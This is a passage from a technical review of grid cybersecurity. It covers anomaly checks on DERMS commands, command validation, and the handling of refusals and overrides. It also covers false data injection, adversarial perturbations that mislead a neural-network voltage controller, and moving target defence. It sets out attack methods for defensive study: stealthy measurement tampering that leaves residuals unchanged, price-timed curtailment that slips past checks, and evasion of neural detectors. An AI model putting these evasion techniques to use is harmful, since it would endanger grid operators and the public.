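The attacker in Blakely's study controls the DERMS account or the identity of one or more RTUs, through theft, altered firmware or an insider. Their instructions travel by the normal route and carry values within the equipment's permitted range. The attacker knows what equipment is on the feeder and can read the next day's public electricity prices. Blakely assumes that the attacker cannot alter the measurements, the prices or the checks themselves.

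The tests used computer models of two standard feeders. The 123-bus feeder has 25 solar plants, 3 batteries and 7 voltage regulators, which are transformers that adjust voltage in steps. The control centre receives a voltage reading from every bus, or connection point. The 8500-node feeder has 4,896 buses in this version, 20 solar plants and 12 regulators, but the control centre receives readings from only 1,000 buses. Blakely divided each feeder into five zones with one RTU each. The tests used 2024 sunlight data from Fresno, California, along with the state's electricity prices and system load.

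A simulated DERMS lowers the limit on solar output on these feeders when a plant's voltage rises above 1.05 pu or when the electricity price is negative, as often happens around midday in spring. At −$20 per megawatt-hour, for example, the limit is 60% of an inverter's rated power. Each run simulated 30 days of normal operation, from which the checks learned, and then nine attacks. Five runs on each feeder produced 11,257 attack instructions and 34,951 legitimate ones.

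For each new instruction, the context check records ten numbers. Five are voltages: the one at the device, the mean, highest and lowest at monitored buses within two connections of it, and the highest on the feeder. Two more encode the hour as a position on a circle, so that 23:00 and midnight count as close together. The last three are the electricity price, the load on the whole power system and the strength of the sunlight. The check then finds the 25 past instructions to the same type of device whose ten numbers were most similar, and calculates a score:

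s = | v/c − median of (vⱼ/cⱼ) |

Here v is the new value and c is the largest value sent to that device during the learning period. Similarly, vⱼ and cⱼ are the same quantities for each of the 25 past instructions. Dividing by c makes inverters of different sizes comparable. If s exceeds a threshold, the check rejects the instruction.

Suppose sites A to E are on such a feeder. On a mild spring day the price is −$20, so the DERMS limits each site to 60 kW and the voltage is 1.05 pu. On a hot summer day the price is positive, and heavy demand lowers the voltage by 0.02 pu. All five sites can therefore run at 100 kW, and the voltage is again 1.05 pu.

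On the hot day, an attacker using the DERMS account sends site A a limit of 60 kW. The DERMS had allowed full power in most of the 25 similar moments, so the median is 1.00 and the score is |0.60 − 1.00| = 0.40. This exceeds an illustrative threshold of 0.30, so the check rejects the instruction. On the spring day, the median would have been 0.60 and the same instruction would have scored zero. Site A's voltage was identical on both days, so the check could distinguish them only by price and system load.

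A limit of 80 kW on the hot day would score only 0.20 and pass. If the attacker sent it to all five sites, the feeder would lose 100 kW of solar power.

To set the thresholds, Blakely held back the last seven days of normal operation and scored those instructions against the earlier ones. The starting threshold for each type of device was the score that 1% of its held-back instructions exceeded. Blakely then raised the thresholds until the check refused no more than 1% of held-back instructions across all types. A minimum threshold ensured that moving a regulator by one step never caused a refusal. A lower threshold would catch smaller cuts in output but refuse more legitimate instructions.

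### What the two checks caught

The table gives the share of instructions that each check refused, across both feeders. Every column includes the basic rules about roles and zones.

| Instructions | Lookup | Context check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider abuse: a burst of 0 kW setpoints to DERs | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| DER aggregation: every DER in a zone held at 0 kW | 0% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Cuts to DERs that share vulnerable firmware | 0% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
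| Price-timed cuts to solar output | 0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| A zone's regulators held at 0.95 pu | 100% | 84.2% | 100% |
| Breakers opened with a stolen credential | 88.2% | 0% | 88.2% |
| Breakers opened during a ransomware attack | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Breakers opened after a long intrusion | 95.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| Probing and commanding safety controllers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate instructions | 16.26% | 1.28% | 16.83% |

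The lookup missed every instruction in the four attacks that used familiar values. The context check does not cover breakers, but the lookup caught nearly all of the breaker attacks because they used combinations of sender, device and value that had never occurred in normal operation.

Together, the two checks refused 90.4% of all attack instructions, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of attacks, because most of the instructions went to breakers. The checks refused 69.5% of instructions to DERs and regulators, which is the more relevant figure for sites A to E. The context check alone refused 67.8% of these.

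The lookup also refused far more legitimate instructions. Blakely's DERMS sends about eight setpoints an hour, so a false denial rate of 16.26% would mean about 31 wrong refusals a day, compared with two or three at 1.28%. Blakely had set both checks to refuse 1% of instructions in the held-back week, but only the context check stayed close to that rate afterwards. The range of values learned in spring was probably too narrow for summer. Using the lookup only for breakers may make sense, since it adds less than two percentage points for DERs and regulators. Blakely did not test that arrangement, so its false denial rate is unknown.

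### Ordinary cuts at the wrong time

Among the attacks on DERs and regulators, the context check did worst against price-timed curtailment. The attacker waits for a midday hour when the price is not negative, then limits every solar plant in a zone to a value that the DERMS has used before. The check refused 6.5% of these instructions on the smaller feeder and none on the larger one. The five runs on each feeder each used one randomly chosen limit, so they tested only five sizes of cut, most of them small. On the smaller feeder, the check refused only the deepest of the five.

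Blakely ran a second test offline to cover the full range, taking recorded moments and replacing each legitimate value with a randomly chosen past limit. When the price was not negative, the check refused 47.3% of these instructions on the smaller feeder and 50.5% on the larger one. It refused 25.2% and 29.5% when the price was negative and such limits were normal. A version that ignored conditions and refused values far from the overall median caught 18.5% and 16.0% of the attack instructions.

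Information about conditions therefore helps a great deal, although about half of the instructions still pass. Those that pass also do less damage. The average attempt cut output by 17% of rated power on the smaller feeder and 15% on the larger one, less than half as much as with the version that ignored conditions.

Voltage readings alone were of little use on the smaller feeder. A version that used only the five voltages rejected 15.5% of the attack instructions there and 37.8% on the larger feeder.

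Missing sensors caused a different failure. If no bus within two connections of a device reports a voltage, the check cannot assess instructions to that device and lets them all through. On the larger feeder, 26.6% of the live attack instructions to DERs and regulators went to such devices. The check blocked none of these, but blocked 84.5% of the rest. An attacker who learned where the sensors were could target the devices the check cannot protect.

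### From simulated operators to real ones

Blakely's results come from one region's data for one year and simulated operators that follow fixed rules. The simulated DERMS sets its limits by voltage and price, which are two of the ten numbers the check uses. Real operators also respond to maintenance, contracts and storms, so their past instructions would be less regular. Keeping false denials at 1% would then require higher thresholds, which would let more attacks through.

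Emergencies are a particular problem because the check always compares an instruction with 25 past ones, even if none of them came from a similar situation. In an event that the feeder has not experienced before, the check could refuse the instruction that the operator needs to send. It also refuses every instruction if the service that calculates the scores fails or responds too late. The consequences of a refusal depend on what the device does next, which the following section describes.

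The results also depend on untampered measurements. An attacker who can falsify the voltages or the price feed can make a harmful instruction look normal for the conditions.

Blakely's check runs where instructions leave the control centre, so an attacker who gets into the field network directly, as the Polish attackers did through a cellular router, would bypass it. Running the check in the gateway at site C would prevent this, but the gateway would then need the price, the system load and the voltages at nearby buses. The operator can broadcast the price and system load to every site without collecting any telemetry. The voltages are harder to supply because they would have to come from the neighbours.

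The check also learns from past instructions to every device of the same type on the feeder, and it skips any type with fewer than 200 past instructions. Site C alone might take months to accumulate that many. A version that used only site C's voltage and history would keep the data local, but Blakely did not test one.

### Filters next to the equipment

Idaho National Laboratory, another US government research centre, has built a filter called the Constrained Cyber Communication Device that works next to the equipment. It connects to a protection relay's communication network, reviews incoming commands and blocks any that appear malicious. Engineers did not traditionally design relays to stop an attacker who can send harmful commands within milliseconds. The programme's manager, Jake Gentle, describes the need for "a last line of defense" in the laboratory's news release.

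For a demonstration, the laboratory built a 36-foot mobile substation and connected the device to its full-scale test grid. Electronics360 (2021) reports that researchers then sent the relays a command for a sudden power spike, and the device blocked it immediately. A single blocked command shows that the filter can work, but not how many attacks it would miss or how many legitimate commands it would refuse. Laboratory Equipment's *New Technology Shows Promise in Detecting, Blocking Grid Cyberattacks* mentions plans for several more months of testing before companies could license the technology. The project also developed a companion device that uses network and physical data to assess the state of the power system from inside the substation.

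Idaho National Laboratory's *Protective Relay Permissive Communication* also describes research into a simpler precaution, which is to switch a relay to a limited state where only its most essential functions operate. An attacker then has fewer functions to misuse, whatever credentials they have.

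## How can a device recognise an unsafe instruction, and what happens when it refuses?

Command validation means calculating an instruction's physical effect on the grid before the equipment carries it out. Checks on the sender and on past behaviour do not show this effect. Validation matters even without an attacker, because an authorised operator can send an unsafe setpoint by mistake, as Hossen and Sadeque (2021) point out in *On Stability, Ancillary Services, Operation, and Security of Smart Inverters*.

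### Calculating the effect in advance

A typical check has five steps:

1. A gateway near the equipment intercepts the instruction and holds it.
2. The gateway updates a model of the local grid with the latest measurements and switch positions.
3. It applies the instruction to the model, for example by opening a breaker or raising an inverter's output, and calculates the voltages and currents that would follow.
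4. It compares the results with the limits, such as a voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu or the largest current a cable can carry.
5. It forwards the instruction if everything stays within the limits and blocks it otherwise. If the calculation is slow, the gateway delays the instruction until the result is ready.

The third step usually relies on a power-flow calculation. At each bus *i*, the power that generators produce, minus the power that customers use, must equal the power that leaves along the lines:

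P(generated) − P(used) = Σₖ VᵢVₖ [Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ)]

Here V is the voltage at a bus, θ is its phase angle, and G and B describe the lines between bus *i* and each other bus *k*. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power. Opening a line changes G and B, while a new setpoint changes the power generated. The computer then solves for the voltages and angles that satisfy both equations at every bus. No formula gives them directly, so the computer starts with a guess and improves it step by step.

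ABB's patent *Secured control of circuit breakers in a digital substation* applies this method to commands that open or close a breaker. A later patent, Hitachi Energy's *Securing against malicious control of circuit breakers in electrical substations*, uses a smaller model that covers only the substation and its directly connected neighbours. The method predicts the voltage at each point in that model and blocks the command if any voltage would leave its permitted range. This takes far less data than a model of the whole network, which suits local control, but the model cannot show an overload further away. Patents don't have to show how well their methods work, so evidence on accuracy has to come from research.

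### Speed and accuracy

*Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) connects a power-flow calculation to Bro, an open-source network traffic monitor. Bro reads each DNP3 message and passes any instruction that would change the grid to a program in the control centre, which calculates the effect. Programs in the substations take readings directly from the sensors and track which instructions reach the equipment, so that a comparison reveals any tampering on the way.

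The team counted the grid as insecure if any transmission line carried more than its limit. On a model of Poland's high-voltage network with 2,736 buses, opening three heavily loaded lines at once caused an overload in more than 90% of attempts. Operators already run contingency analysis, but it usually simulates the loss of one component at a time and can miss an attack on several lines. *Semantic Security Analysis of SCADA Networks to Detect Malicious Control Commands*, an earlier paper on the same method, found this with three lines on a 30-bus model.

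On the Polish model, a full power-flow calculation took about 600 milliseconds. A common shortcut replaces the equations with straight-line approximations and is far faster, but it missed 20% of the overloads on the 30-bus model. Lin and colleagues kept the full equations but started from the last known state of the grid, accepted a less precise answer, and stopped after two to four rounds. This cut the time to less than 200 milliseconds. Their method missed 0.01% of overloads on average, and its false-alarm rate was 0.78% on the worst of the four models.

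These figures are less impressive than they look because the error rates measure only how well the fast method reproduces the slower, full calculation, which the team treated as correct. They don't show how often the check would refuse an instruction that an operator had good reason to send, or what would happen if the model had the wrong data for a line.

Lin and colleagues also chose to undo harmful instructions instead of holding every instruction until the check finishes. Relays can already reclose a breaker about half a second after it opens, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. In the team's design, the breaker opens as instructed, and the relay recloses it if the check has found an overload. The relay takes up to 167 milliseconds to carry out the instruction and then waits another 500, so the check has up to 667 milliseconds to finish. Legitimate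 instructions are not delayed. However, the line is briefly out of service during an attack, and the method works only for actions that equipment can reverse quickly.

### Instability that passes in seconds

A power-flow calculation describes the grid after it has settled, so it can miss a dangerous swing before then. Mashima, Chen and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics* by disconnecting one generator in a 37-bus model. In the power-flow calculation, every voltage settled between 0.983 and 1.030 pu and the busiest line carried 81% of its limit, so the command looked harmless. A dynamic simulation, which follows the grid from moment to moment, showed the frequency falling from 60 Hz to 58.62 Hz before recovering to about 59.8 Hz. It stayed below 59.0 Hz for more than seven seconds,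 but the standard the team used allows only a tenth of a second.

In their design, the substation gateway holds each incoming command and reports it to a separate computer in the control centre. The gateway is convenient for this because it already translates every command between protocols. The computer simulates the next 30 seconds with and without the command, and blocks the command if it makes the outcome worse. The team recommends keeping this computer physically separate from the SCADA server and letting it collect its own measurements, so that an attacker who takes over the server cannot also control the check.

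The check takes about one second, including communication and a safety margin. This is slightly too long, because when the 37-bus grid lost a generator, the operator's recovery commands could be delayed by only about 0.9 seconds. Mashima and colleagues suggest letting a share of commands through without delay, chosen at random or by type, but those commands would reach the equipment before the check had finished. Another option is to simplify the model. Reducing the grid to 23 buses shortened the simulation from 458 to 298 milliseconds, which would bring the total below 0.9 seconds but lose some detail. A 2,000-bus model took around ten seconds, so this method isn't practical for holding urgent commands on a network of that size.

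### Checks at small substations

If telemetry has to stay local, commands should be checked at the field station rather than the control centre. *An integrated testbed for locally monitoring SCADA systems in smart grids* describes a monitor for a single field station. It checks commands before they take effect, and it checks sensor readings so that only consistent and safe ones update its model. In one simulated attack on a transformer, the researchers let the commands through to observe the outcome. The monitor raised an alert when a command would push the voltage too high, then gave a warning at every reading after the transformer carried it out.

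Later work has brought this approach closer to use on real equipment. *Securing Smart Grids Locally using a Power Flow-based Intrusion Detection System* adds a real-time power-flow calculation that can run at field stations, mainly those between the medium- and low-voltage networks. Researchers also extended the checks to neighbouring stations, first in simulation and then on hardware, in *Evaluating a Process-Aware IDS for Smart Grids on Distributed Hardware*. *Real-world case studies for a process-aware IDS* (2025) continues this work.

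Most tests of command validation still run entirely in software. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) warns that such tests may not reproduce how devices and networks interact in a real substation, and presents a testbed that includes physical hardware. The accuracy figures from Lin, Mashima and their colleagues both come from simulated grids.

### An inverter's own limits

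An inverter can also run simpler checks that need no model of the feeder. Hossen and Sadeque's review describes three. The first uses the inverter's power rating S, which limits the combination of active power P and reactive power Q:

P² + Q² ≤ S²

If the inverter at site C is rated at 100 kVA, it should refuse a setpoint of 100 kW and 40 kvar of reactive power, because delivering both together would require about 108 kVA.

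The second check tests the setpoint against a stability boundary, which depends on the voltage of the inverter's internal DC supply, the grid voltage and the impedance between the inverter and the grid. The boundary is tighter where the impedance is high, such as at the end of a long feeder, so a setpoint that is safe at one site may be unsafe at another. The third check uses a digital twin, a simplified simulation of the inverter, to predict how the inverter would behave while moving to the new setpoint. The review gives no detection rates for any of the three checks.

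These checks protect the inverter and catch many operator errors, but they cannot show whether the feeder has capacity for the power. A setpoint of 100 kW with no reactive power is within the rating of every inverter at sites A to E.

### Five safe instructions that are unsafe together

Suppose all five sites are at zero output, the voltage is 1.02 pu, and the resistance between them and the rest of the grid is 0.08 pu on a base of 1 MVA. On that base, 100 kW is 0.1 pu. If reactive power stays the same, the change in voltage is roughly

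ΔV ≈ R × ΔP = 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 pu

The earlier examples used a round figure of 0.01 pu per 100 kW, but this one uses 0.008 pu. An attacker who controls the DERMS sends all five sites a setpoint of 100 kW at the same moment. Each gateway predicts a voltage of 1.028 pu, well below the limit of 1.05 pu, and accepts. Together the sites add 500 kW and raise the voltage by 0.04 pu to 1.06 pu, which breaches the limit.

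Every gateway calculated its own effect correctly but assumed that the other four sites would stay at zero. If the setpoints had arrived one at a time, with a fresh voltage reading before each decision, sites A, B and C would have accepted and the voltage would have reached 1.044 pu. Site D would then have predicted 1.052 pu and refused. One defence is therefore to make each gateway wait a different length of time and measure the voltage again before it decides. This requires no communication between sites, but it slows every increase in output, and it fails if two sites act before either can measure the other's effect.

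The sites could instead send one another the changes they have been asked to make. Site C would add up the five requests, predict 1.06 pu and refuse. This requires only five numbers in kilowatts and the resistance, which someone has to update whenever switches change the layout of the feeder. No site needs another's stored telemetry. But an attacker who controls site B can announce a large increase that the site will not make, and the other sites will then refuse valid setpoints. Mashima and colleagues raise the same concern about substations that rely on data from their neighbours.

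A third option is to divide the available capacity in advance. The voltage can rise by 0.03 pu, which corresponds to 375 kW, so each of the five sites gets a fixed limit of 75 kW. An attacker cannot defeat this with false messages because the method uses no messages. The drawback is wasted solar power. If four sites are out of service, the fifth still has to stop at 75 kW, although it could safely produce 100 kW.

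A central checker has access to all five setpoints, but it has to simulate them together before deciding which to accept. Mashima and colleagues simulate every combination of accepted and rejected commands in parallel. The second command needs two pairs of simulations, the third needs four, and the fifth would need 16. This is manageable for a few commands at a time, which is normal in the substations they studied. A DERMS that sends setpoints to hundreds of sites at once would need a different method.

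Physical checks can also miss harmful instructions, even with better communication. The price-timed cuts to solar output that Blakely tested need not breach any voltage or current limit, so command validation would let them through. Blakely's comparison with past instructions can catch some of these cuts, but a gateway also needs validation to catch dangerous instructions that resemble past ones.

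### What the equipment does after a refusal

A refusal also affects the grid, because the equipment keeps running at some other setting, so the sender has to know about the refusal. In *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for research on detecting intruders in grid networks, simulated RTUs check each command and reply with a negative confirmation if it is invalid or impossible to carry out. Without such a reply, the DERMS would base its next decisions on a setpoint that site C never adopted.

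A device that refuses an instruction can most simply hold its last setpoint. This is usually safe when the instruction would have raised output, because the grid stays as it was. It is riskier when the instruction would have lowered output. Suppose all five sites are producing 100 kW at 1.06 pu and the operator orders each down to 75 kW. If the gateways wrongly refuse, the overvoltage continues. It may also last a long time, because Blakely's simulated DERMS sends only eight setpoints an hour. Spread evenly over the 28 solar plants and batteries on the smaller feeder, that is one per device every three and a half hours.

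A default curve responds to present conditions. Blakely's simulated DERMS uses one based on the IEEE 1547-2018 standard, which allows full output up to 1.05 pu and then reduces it in a straight line to zero at 1.09 pu. An inverter could follow the same curve by itself after a refusal, using only its own voltage reading. At sites A to E, output would settle where the curve and the feeder agree:

- The curve allows each site a share f = (1.09 − V) / 0.04 of its full output.
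- The feeder's voltage is V = 1.02 + 0.04f.
- Both are true when f = 0.875 and V = 1.055 pu.

Each site would produce 87.5 kW, and the voltage would fall from 1.06 to 1.055 pu, halving the breach but not ending it. The curve that ESIG recommends starts only above 1.06 pu, so it would not reduce output.

The gateway could also check the instruction with a second source. This helps only if the attacker does not control both sources, which is why Mashima and colleagues keep their checking computer away from the SCADA server. A DER has two seconds to obey an order to disable its service, which can be enough time for an automatic query but not for a phone call to the control room.

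Alerting an operator suits setpoints that change over minutes, and the operator can consider facts that no model includes, such as a maintenance crew working on the line. Until the operator answers, the device still needs one of the other responses. A sensible design would hold the last setpoint after refusing an increase, follow the default curve after refusing a cut, and alert an operator in both cases. Breakers need separate rules because they have no intermediate setting.

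### Emergency orders

In an emergency, a check that accepts only instructions with a safe result can block one that would help. Suppose the voltage at sites A to E is 1.06 pu and the operator, as a first step, orders each site to cut its power from 100 to 85 kW. The check would refuse the order because the voltage would fall only to 1.054 pu, which is still above the limit.

This is why Mashima and colleagues compare two simulations. If the grid is already unstable, their check blocks only commands that would make things worse. It checks, in order, whether there would be additional breaches of the limits, whether the grid would black out or break into separate parts, how soon that would happen, and how far frequency, voltage or line loading would deviate.

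In one test, the 37-bus grid lost a large generator. The operator disconnected five blocks of customers one after another to restore the balance, which is called load shedding. The table shows the simulated outcome after each order.

| Blocks disconnected | Does the grid break apart? | Frequency deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, after 6.0 seconds | – |
| One | Yes, after 6.3 seconds | – |
| Two | Yes, after 6.8 seconds | – |
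| Three | Yes, after 8.6 seconds | – |
| Four | No | 0.68 Hz |
| Five | No | 0.49 Hz |

The check allowed the first three orders because each delayed the break-up, although none would have saved the grid. It also allowed every load-shedding order in four other emergencies, making 19 in total. During the same emergencies, the team then sent 100 random commands unrelated to the recovery, such as opening breakers that played no part in it. The check blocked 83, and the other 17 did not destabilise the grid.

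The results support comparing outcomes, although 19 legitimate orders are too few to show that false denials are rare. The rule also tests only for grid stability. An attacker who waits for an emergency could disconnect a hospital instead of a warehouse, and the order would pass the check if it helped the frequency recover.

A local device can sometimes confirm an emergency by itself. A gateway that receives a load-shedding order can measure the grid's frequency to check whether it is low. Controlling the DERMS does not let an attacker fake this reading. But operators also shed load to relieve an overloaded line or prevent an expected shortage, and the frequency may then be normal. A gateway that required low frequency for every load-shedding order would therefore block some legitimate ones.

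### Overriding a refusal

Operators need a way to override a refusal. In Lin and colleagues' design, an operator who disagrees with the check turns it off, sends the command again and turns it back on. This is simple, but an attacker's commands can also pass while the check is off. An attacker who has stolen the operator's account may be able to turn off the check themselves.

A safer override would apply to one instruction for one device and expire after a few minutes. A second person would sign it with a key that is not stored on the DERMS, so an attacker who took over the DERMS could not issue an override with that access alone. The override should not lift the inverter's own limits, since an inverter cannot exceed its physical capacity even in an emergency.

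But two signatures take time, and the recovery orders in the 37-bus grid could be delayed by only 0.9 seconds. Orders that urgent have to be approved in advance. A gateway might store a signed permission to shed a certain block of load, with the permission becoming valid only when the gateway's own frequency reading drops below a set level. People would still need to approve slower or unusual orders.

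### Making a device refuse valid orders

Local refusal may allow an attacker who can falsify measurements to block legitimate instructions without stealing a credential or sending an instruction.

Suppose the true voltage at site C is 1.06 pu, but an attacker has altered the reading to 0.955. The operator orders site C to shut down. The gateway predicts that losing 100 kW will lower the voltage by 0.008 pu to 0.947, just below the minimum of 0.95, and refuses. The site keeps producing and the overvoltage continues. Comparing outcomes doesn't help here, because the false reading makes the shutdown appear to cause a new breach.

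Lin and colleagues protect against some of this by reading the sensors directly. They do not trust the computers that relay measurements from a substation, but they do trust the sensors, because physically tampering with many of them in different places is hard. That assumption is reasonable for a transmission network, where many sensors can be checked against one another, but weaker at a solar site with a single meter, where tampering with one device is enough.

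If the gateway finds that its readings conflict, it could stop predicting the feeder's voltage and apply only the inverter's own limits. Valid orders would then get through, but so would the five simultaneous setpoints of 100 kW, and an attacker could falsify readings to switch off the stricter check. Refusing every order while the readings conflict would block those setpoints, but it would block valid orders too. Accepting cuts and refusing increases is not always safe either, because switching off many solar plants at once can itself be an attack.

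How a device should handle a doubtful instruction depends on the size of the site. A single household battery does little harm if it carries out a bad instruction, so it can reasonably accept doubtful ones. A gateway that controls a large solar plant or a breaker should check them against a second source.

### The cost of false denials

Refusals create work for operators even when there is no attacker. With eight setpoints an hour and Blakely's false denial rate of 1.28%, a feeder would have about 2.5 wrong refusals a day, and a utility with 1,000 such feeders would have roughly 2,500. If an operator spent five minutes on each, the work would fill about 26 eight-hour shifts a day. The true number would probably be higher, because the eight setpoints an hour exclude instructions from people and other control programs.

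Real attacks would be hard to find among so many false refusals. Suppose an attacker sends harmful setpoints to five sites on one of the 1,000 feeders in one day. Blakely's check caught 67.8% of attack instructions to DERs and regulators, so it would stop about three of the five. Operators would then have to pick out those three refusals from 2,500 false ones. Blakely notes that frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore and distrust a detector, and thinks even a 1% false denial rate is unlikely to be acceptable in practice without further adjustment.

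Operators could reduce their workload by letting devices handle single refusals automatically and raising an alarm only for clusters. If false denials were independent, three or more would occur on the same feeder in the same hour only about three times a day across all 1,000 feeders. The attack on five sites would stand out from these chance clusters.

False denials are unlikely to be independent, though, because a heatwave or storm creates unfamiliar conditions on many feeders at once. They would cluster on the days when operators have the least time to review them.

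## What keeps a local AI controller safe when its measurements are false?

A local AI controller chooses its own output from its measurements, so a gateway has no incoming command to check. An attacker who alters those measurements can steer the equipment without stealing a credential or sending a command. Engineers can try to detect the false readings, or they can restrict the controller's actions so that a wrong decision does limited damage.

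### How false readings become harmful actions

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trained a voltage controller on the standard 123-bus feeder with 20 solar plants. Every simulated hour, a neural network receives the voltage at each bus, the charge in each battery and the equipment's previous settings. It estimates the long-term value of each available action, such as moving a regulator by one step or changing an inverter's reactive power, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Training gave higher rewards to actions that kept voltages near nominal with low losses and little switching.

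False data injection gives a local AI controller believable but wrong measurements of the grid, so even a perfect controller may choose a harmful action. Adversarial inputs instead exploit the controller's neural network. The attacker uses the network's parameters to calculate which small changes to the readings will push it towards a bad action.

Chung and Zhang simulated an attacker who knew the whole network and could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 pu. The attacker calculated the changes either in one step or by refining them over 20 steps. In 50 simulated days without an attack, the controller failed 650 times to keep a bus voltage within 5% of nominal. It failed 3,000 times under the one-step attack and 5,437 times under the 20-step attack. The 20-step attack did more harm with smaller changes. Only 44% of its altered readings reached the 0.1 pu limit, compared with 92% in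 the one-step attack.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the controller on readings that such attacks have altered. The table shows how often voltages left the permitted range in the same test.

| Controller's training | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Readings altered in one step | 0 | 257 |
| Readings altered in 20 steps | 0 | 0 |

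The zeros are encouraging, and adversarial training also slightly improved the controller's score on true readings. But the zeros apply only to attacks of the size and type that the team tried. A change of 0.1 pu is also twice the permitted deviation from nominal, and a second meter would often expose it. The 650 violations without an attack show that a badly trained controller can do the same kind of harm as a misled one, so a limit on its actions is useful in both cases.

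### Why some false data is invisible

Control rooms look for bad readings by checking whether they fit together. The standard method assumes that

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of measurements, x is the true state of the grid (such as the voltage angle at each bus), and e is measurement noise. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, given the layout and electrical properties of the lines. The computer finds the state that fits the readings best:

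x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those calculated from this estimate. The computer raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

Suppose an attacker picks any false shift *a* and adds c = Ha to the measurements. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Ha) = x̂ + a

and the new residual is

(z + Ha) − H(x̂ + a) = z − Hx̂

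The attack shifts the estimate by exactly *a* but leaves the residual unchanged, a result Liu, Ning and Reiter published in 2009. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) notes that such an attack is no more likely to raise an alarm than ordinary noise. With the full, nonlinear equations, an attacker can achieve the same effect by adding to the measurements the difference between the readings that the false and estimated states would produce.

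A small example of this is two equally accurate meters measuring the same voltage. The best estimate is the average of their readings, and the last column shows how far each reading is from that average.

| | Meter 1 (pu) | Meter 2 (pu) | Estimate (pu) | Difference (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.061 | 1.059 | 1.060 | 0.001 |
| Both readings lowered by 0.05 | 1.011 | 1.009 | 1.010 | 0.001 |
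| Only meter 1 lowered by 0.05 | 1.011 | 1.059 | 1.035 | 0.024 |

An alarm set at 0.005 pu would catch the change to one meter but not the equal change to both.

At a site with a single meter, the estimate always equals the reading, so the residual is always zero and any false value passes. A second meter helps only if the attacker cannot reach both, and even then it does not show which one is wrong. With three meters, the site can identify a single false reading because the other two agree.

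On a larger network, the attacker has to know the measurement matrix H. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite research in which attackers could work it out using 500 to 1,000 intercepted sets of measurements on a 14-bus model. They estimate that collecting these would take a few hours.

### Changing the grid to expose a prepared attack

Moving target defence makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. The operator uses devices on some transmission lines to change their reactance, which is a line's opposition to changes in current. This changes H to H′. An attack prepared with H usually doesn't match H′, so it leaves a residual.

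A poorly chosen change to a line's reactance may fail to expose an attack. Lakshminarayana and Yau prepared two attacks on a four-bus model, then changed the reactance of one line at a time by 20%. Changing line 1 or 2 exposed one attack and left the other with a residual of zero, while changing line 3 or 4 did the reverse. On the 14-bus model, they tried 500 small random changes. Fewer than 10% of these changes gave 90% of attacks at least a 90% chance of being detected.

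The team therefore looked for changes that make H′ as different from H as possible. They measured the difference as the angle between the sets of readings that the two matrices can produce. At an angle of 0.44 radians, 97% of attacks had more than a 95% chance of detection.

Larger changes cost more because they redirect power, and expensive generators may have to replace cheaper ones. In a simulated evening hour, a change that gave 80% of attacks at least a 90% chance of detection raised generation costs by 0.96%. Extending that chance to 90% of attacks raised costs by 2.31%. The operator pays the extra cost whether or not anyone attacks, though the team cites research in which an undetected attack raised costs by up to 28%.

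Combining small line changes with neural networks is cheaper. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) considers an attacker who alters invisible false data so that it also fools a neural network trained to recognise such data. In the paper's defence, ten networks trained on different data vote on each set of measurements. The table shows results on the 14-bus model.

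| Defence | Attacks detected | Preparation time | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks alone | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Large line changes alone | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Ten networks and small line changes | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

Small line changes alone caught only 9% of these attacks. Detectors with fixed defences, including adversarial training, caught none when the attacker could keep studying their latest settings. This comparison gives the ten networks an advantage, because their attacker knew only the original network they were based on. The defence therefore relies on the operator updating the networks faster than an attacker can learn them.

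Operators can also change a line's reactance only within limits, and *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives 20% to 50% as typical. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) reports that most grids lack the lines, meters or devices needed to expose every prepared attack. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) notes that finding a good change is slow, because the computer has to recalculate the cheapest way to run the grid for each candidate. The method needs measurements from across the network in one place, so it suits a transmission control room better than sites A to E.

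### Small secret changes in output

Distributed energy resources can run a similar test by varying their own power. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, designed one for companies that operate many small generators and batteries together but have no model of the feeder. The operator makes small, secret changes to the active power P and reactive power Q of some devices, then looks for the effect in voltage readings from others:

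ΔV ≈ xₚΔP + x_qΔQ + noise

The operator estimates the two coefficients from earlier responses. If a site's voltage readings lack the expected pattern, someone may have replaced or delayed them.

On the feeder at sites A to E, a 10 kW change at site B would move the voltage by only 0.0008 pu. Ordinary noise could hide that, so the operator needs a sequence of changes. Algikar and colleagues used a learning program to choose the size of these changes. In simulations on 13-bus and 123-bus feeders, the program learned to make the changes about ten times smaller without reducing the number of attacks detected. Its best version generally matched or outperformed fixed random changes and other detectors.

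However, the test misses an attacker who adds a constant error to the true reading instead of replacing it, because the pattern is still there. The operator also has to collect voltages from many sites. Site C could avoid this by varying its own output and watching its own meter, but an attacker inside its controller would know the pattern.

### Detectors on small computers

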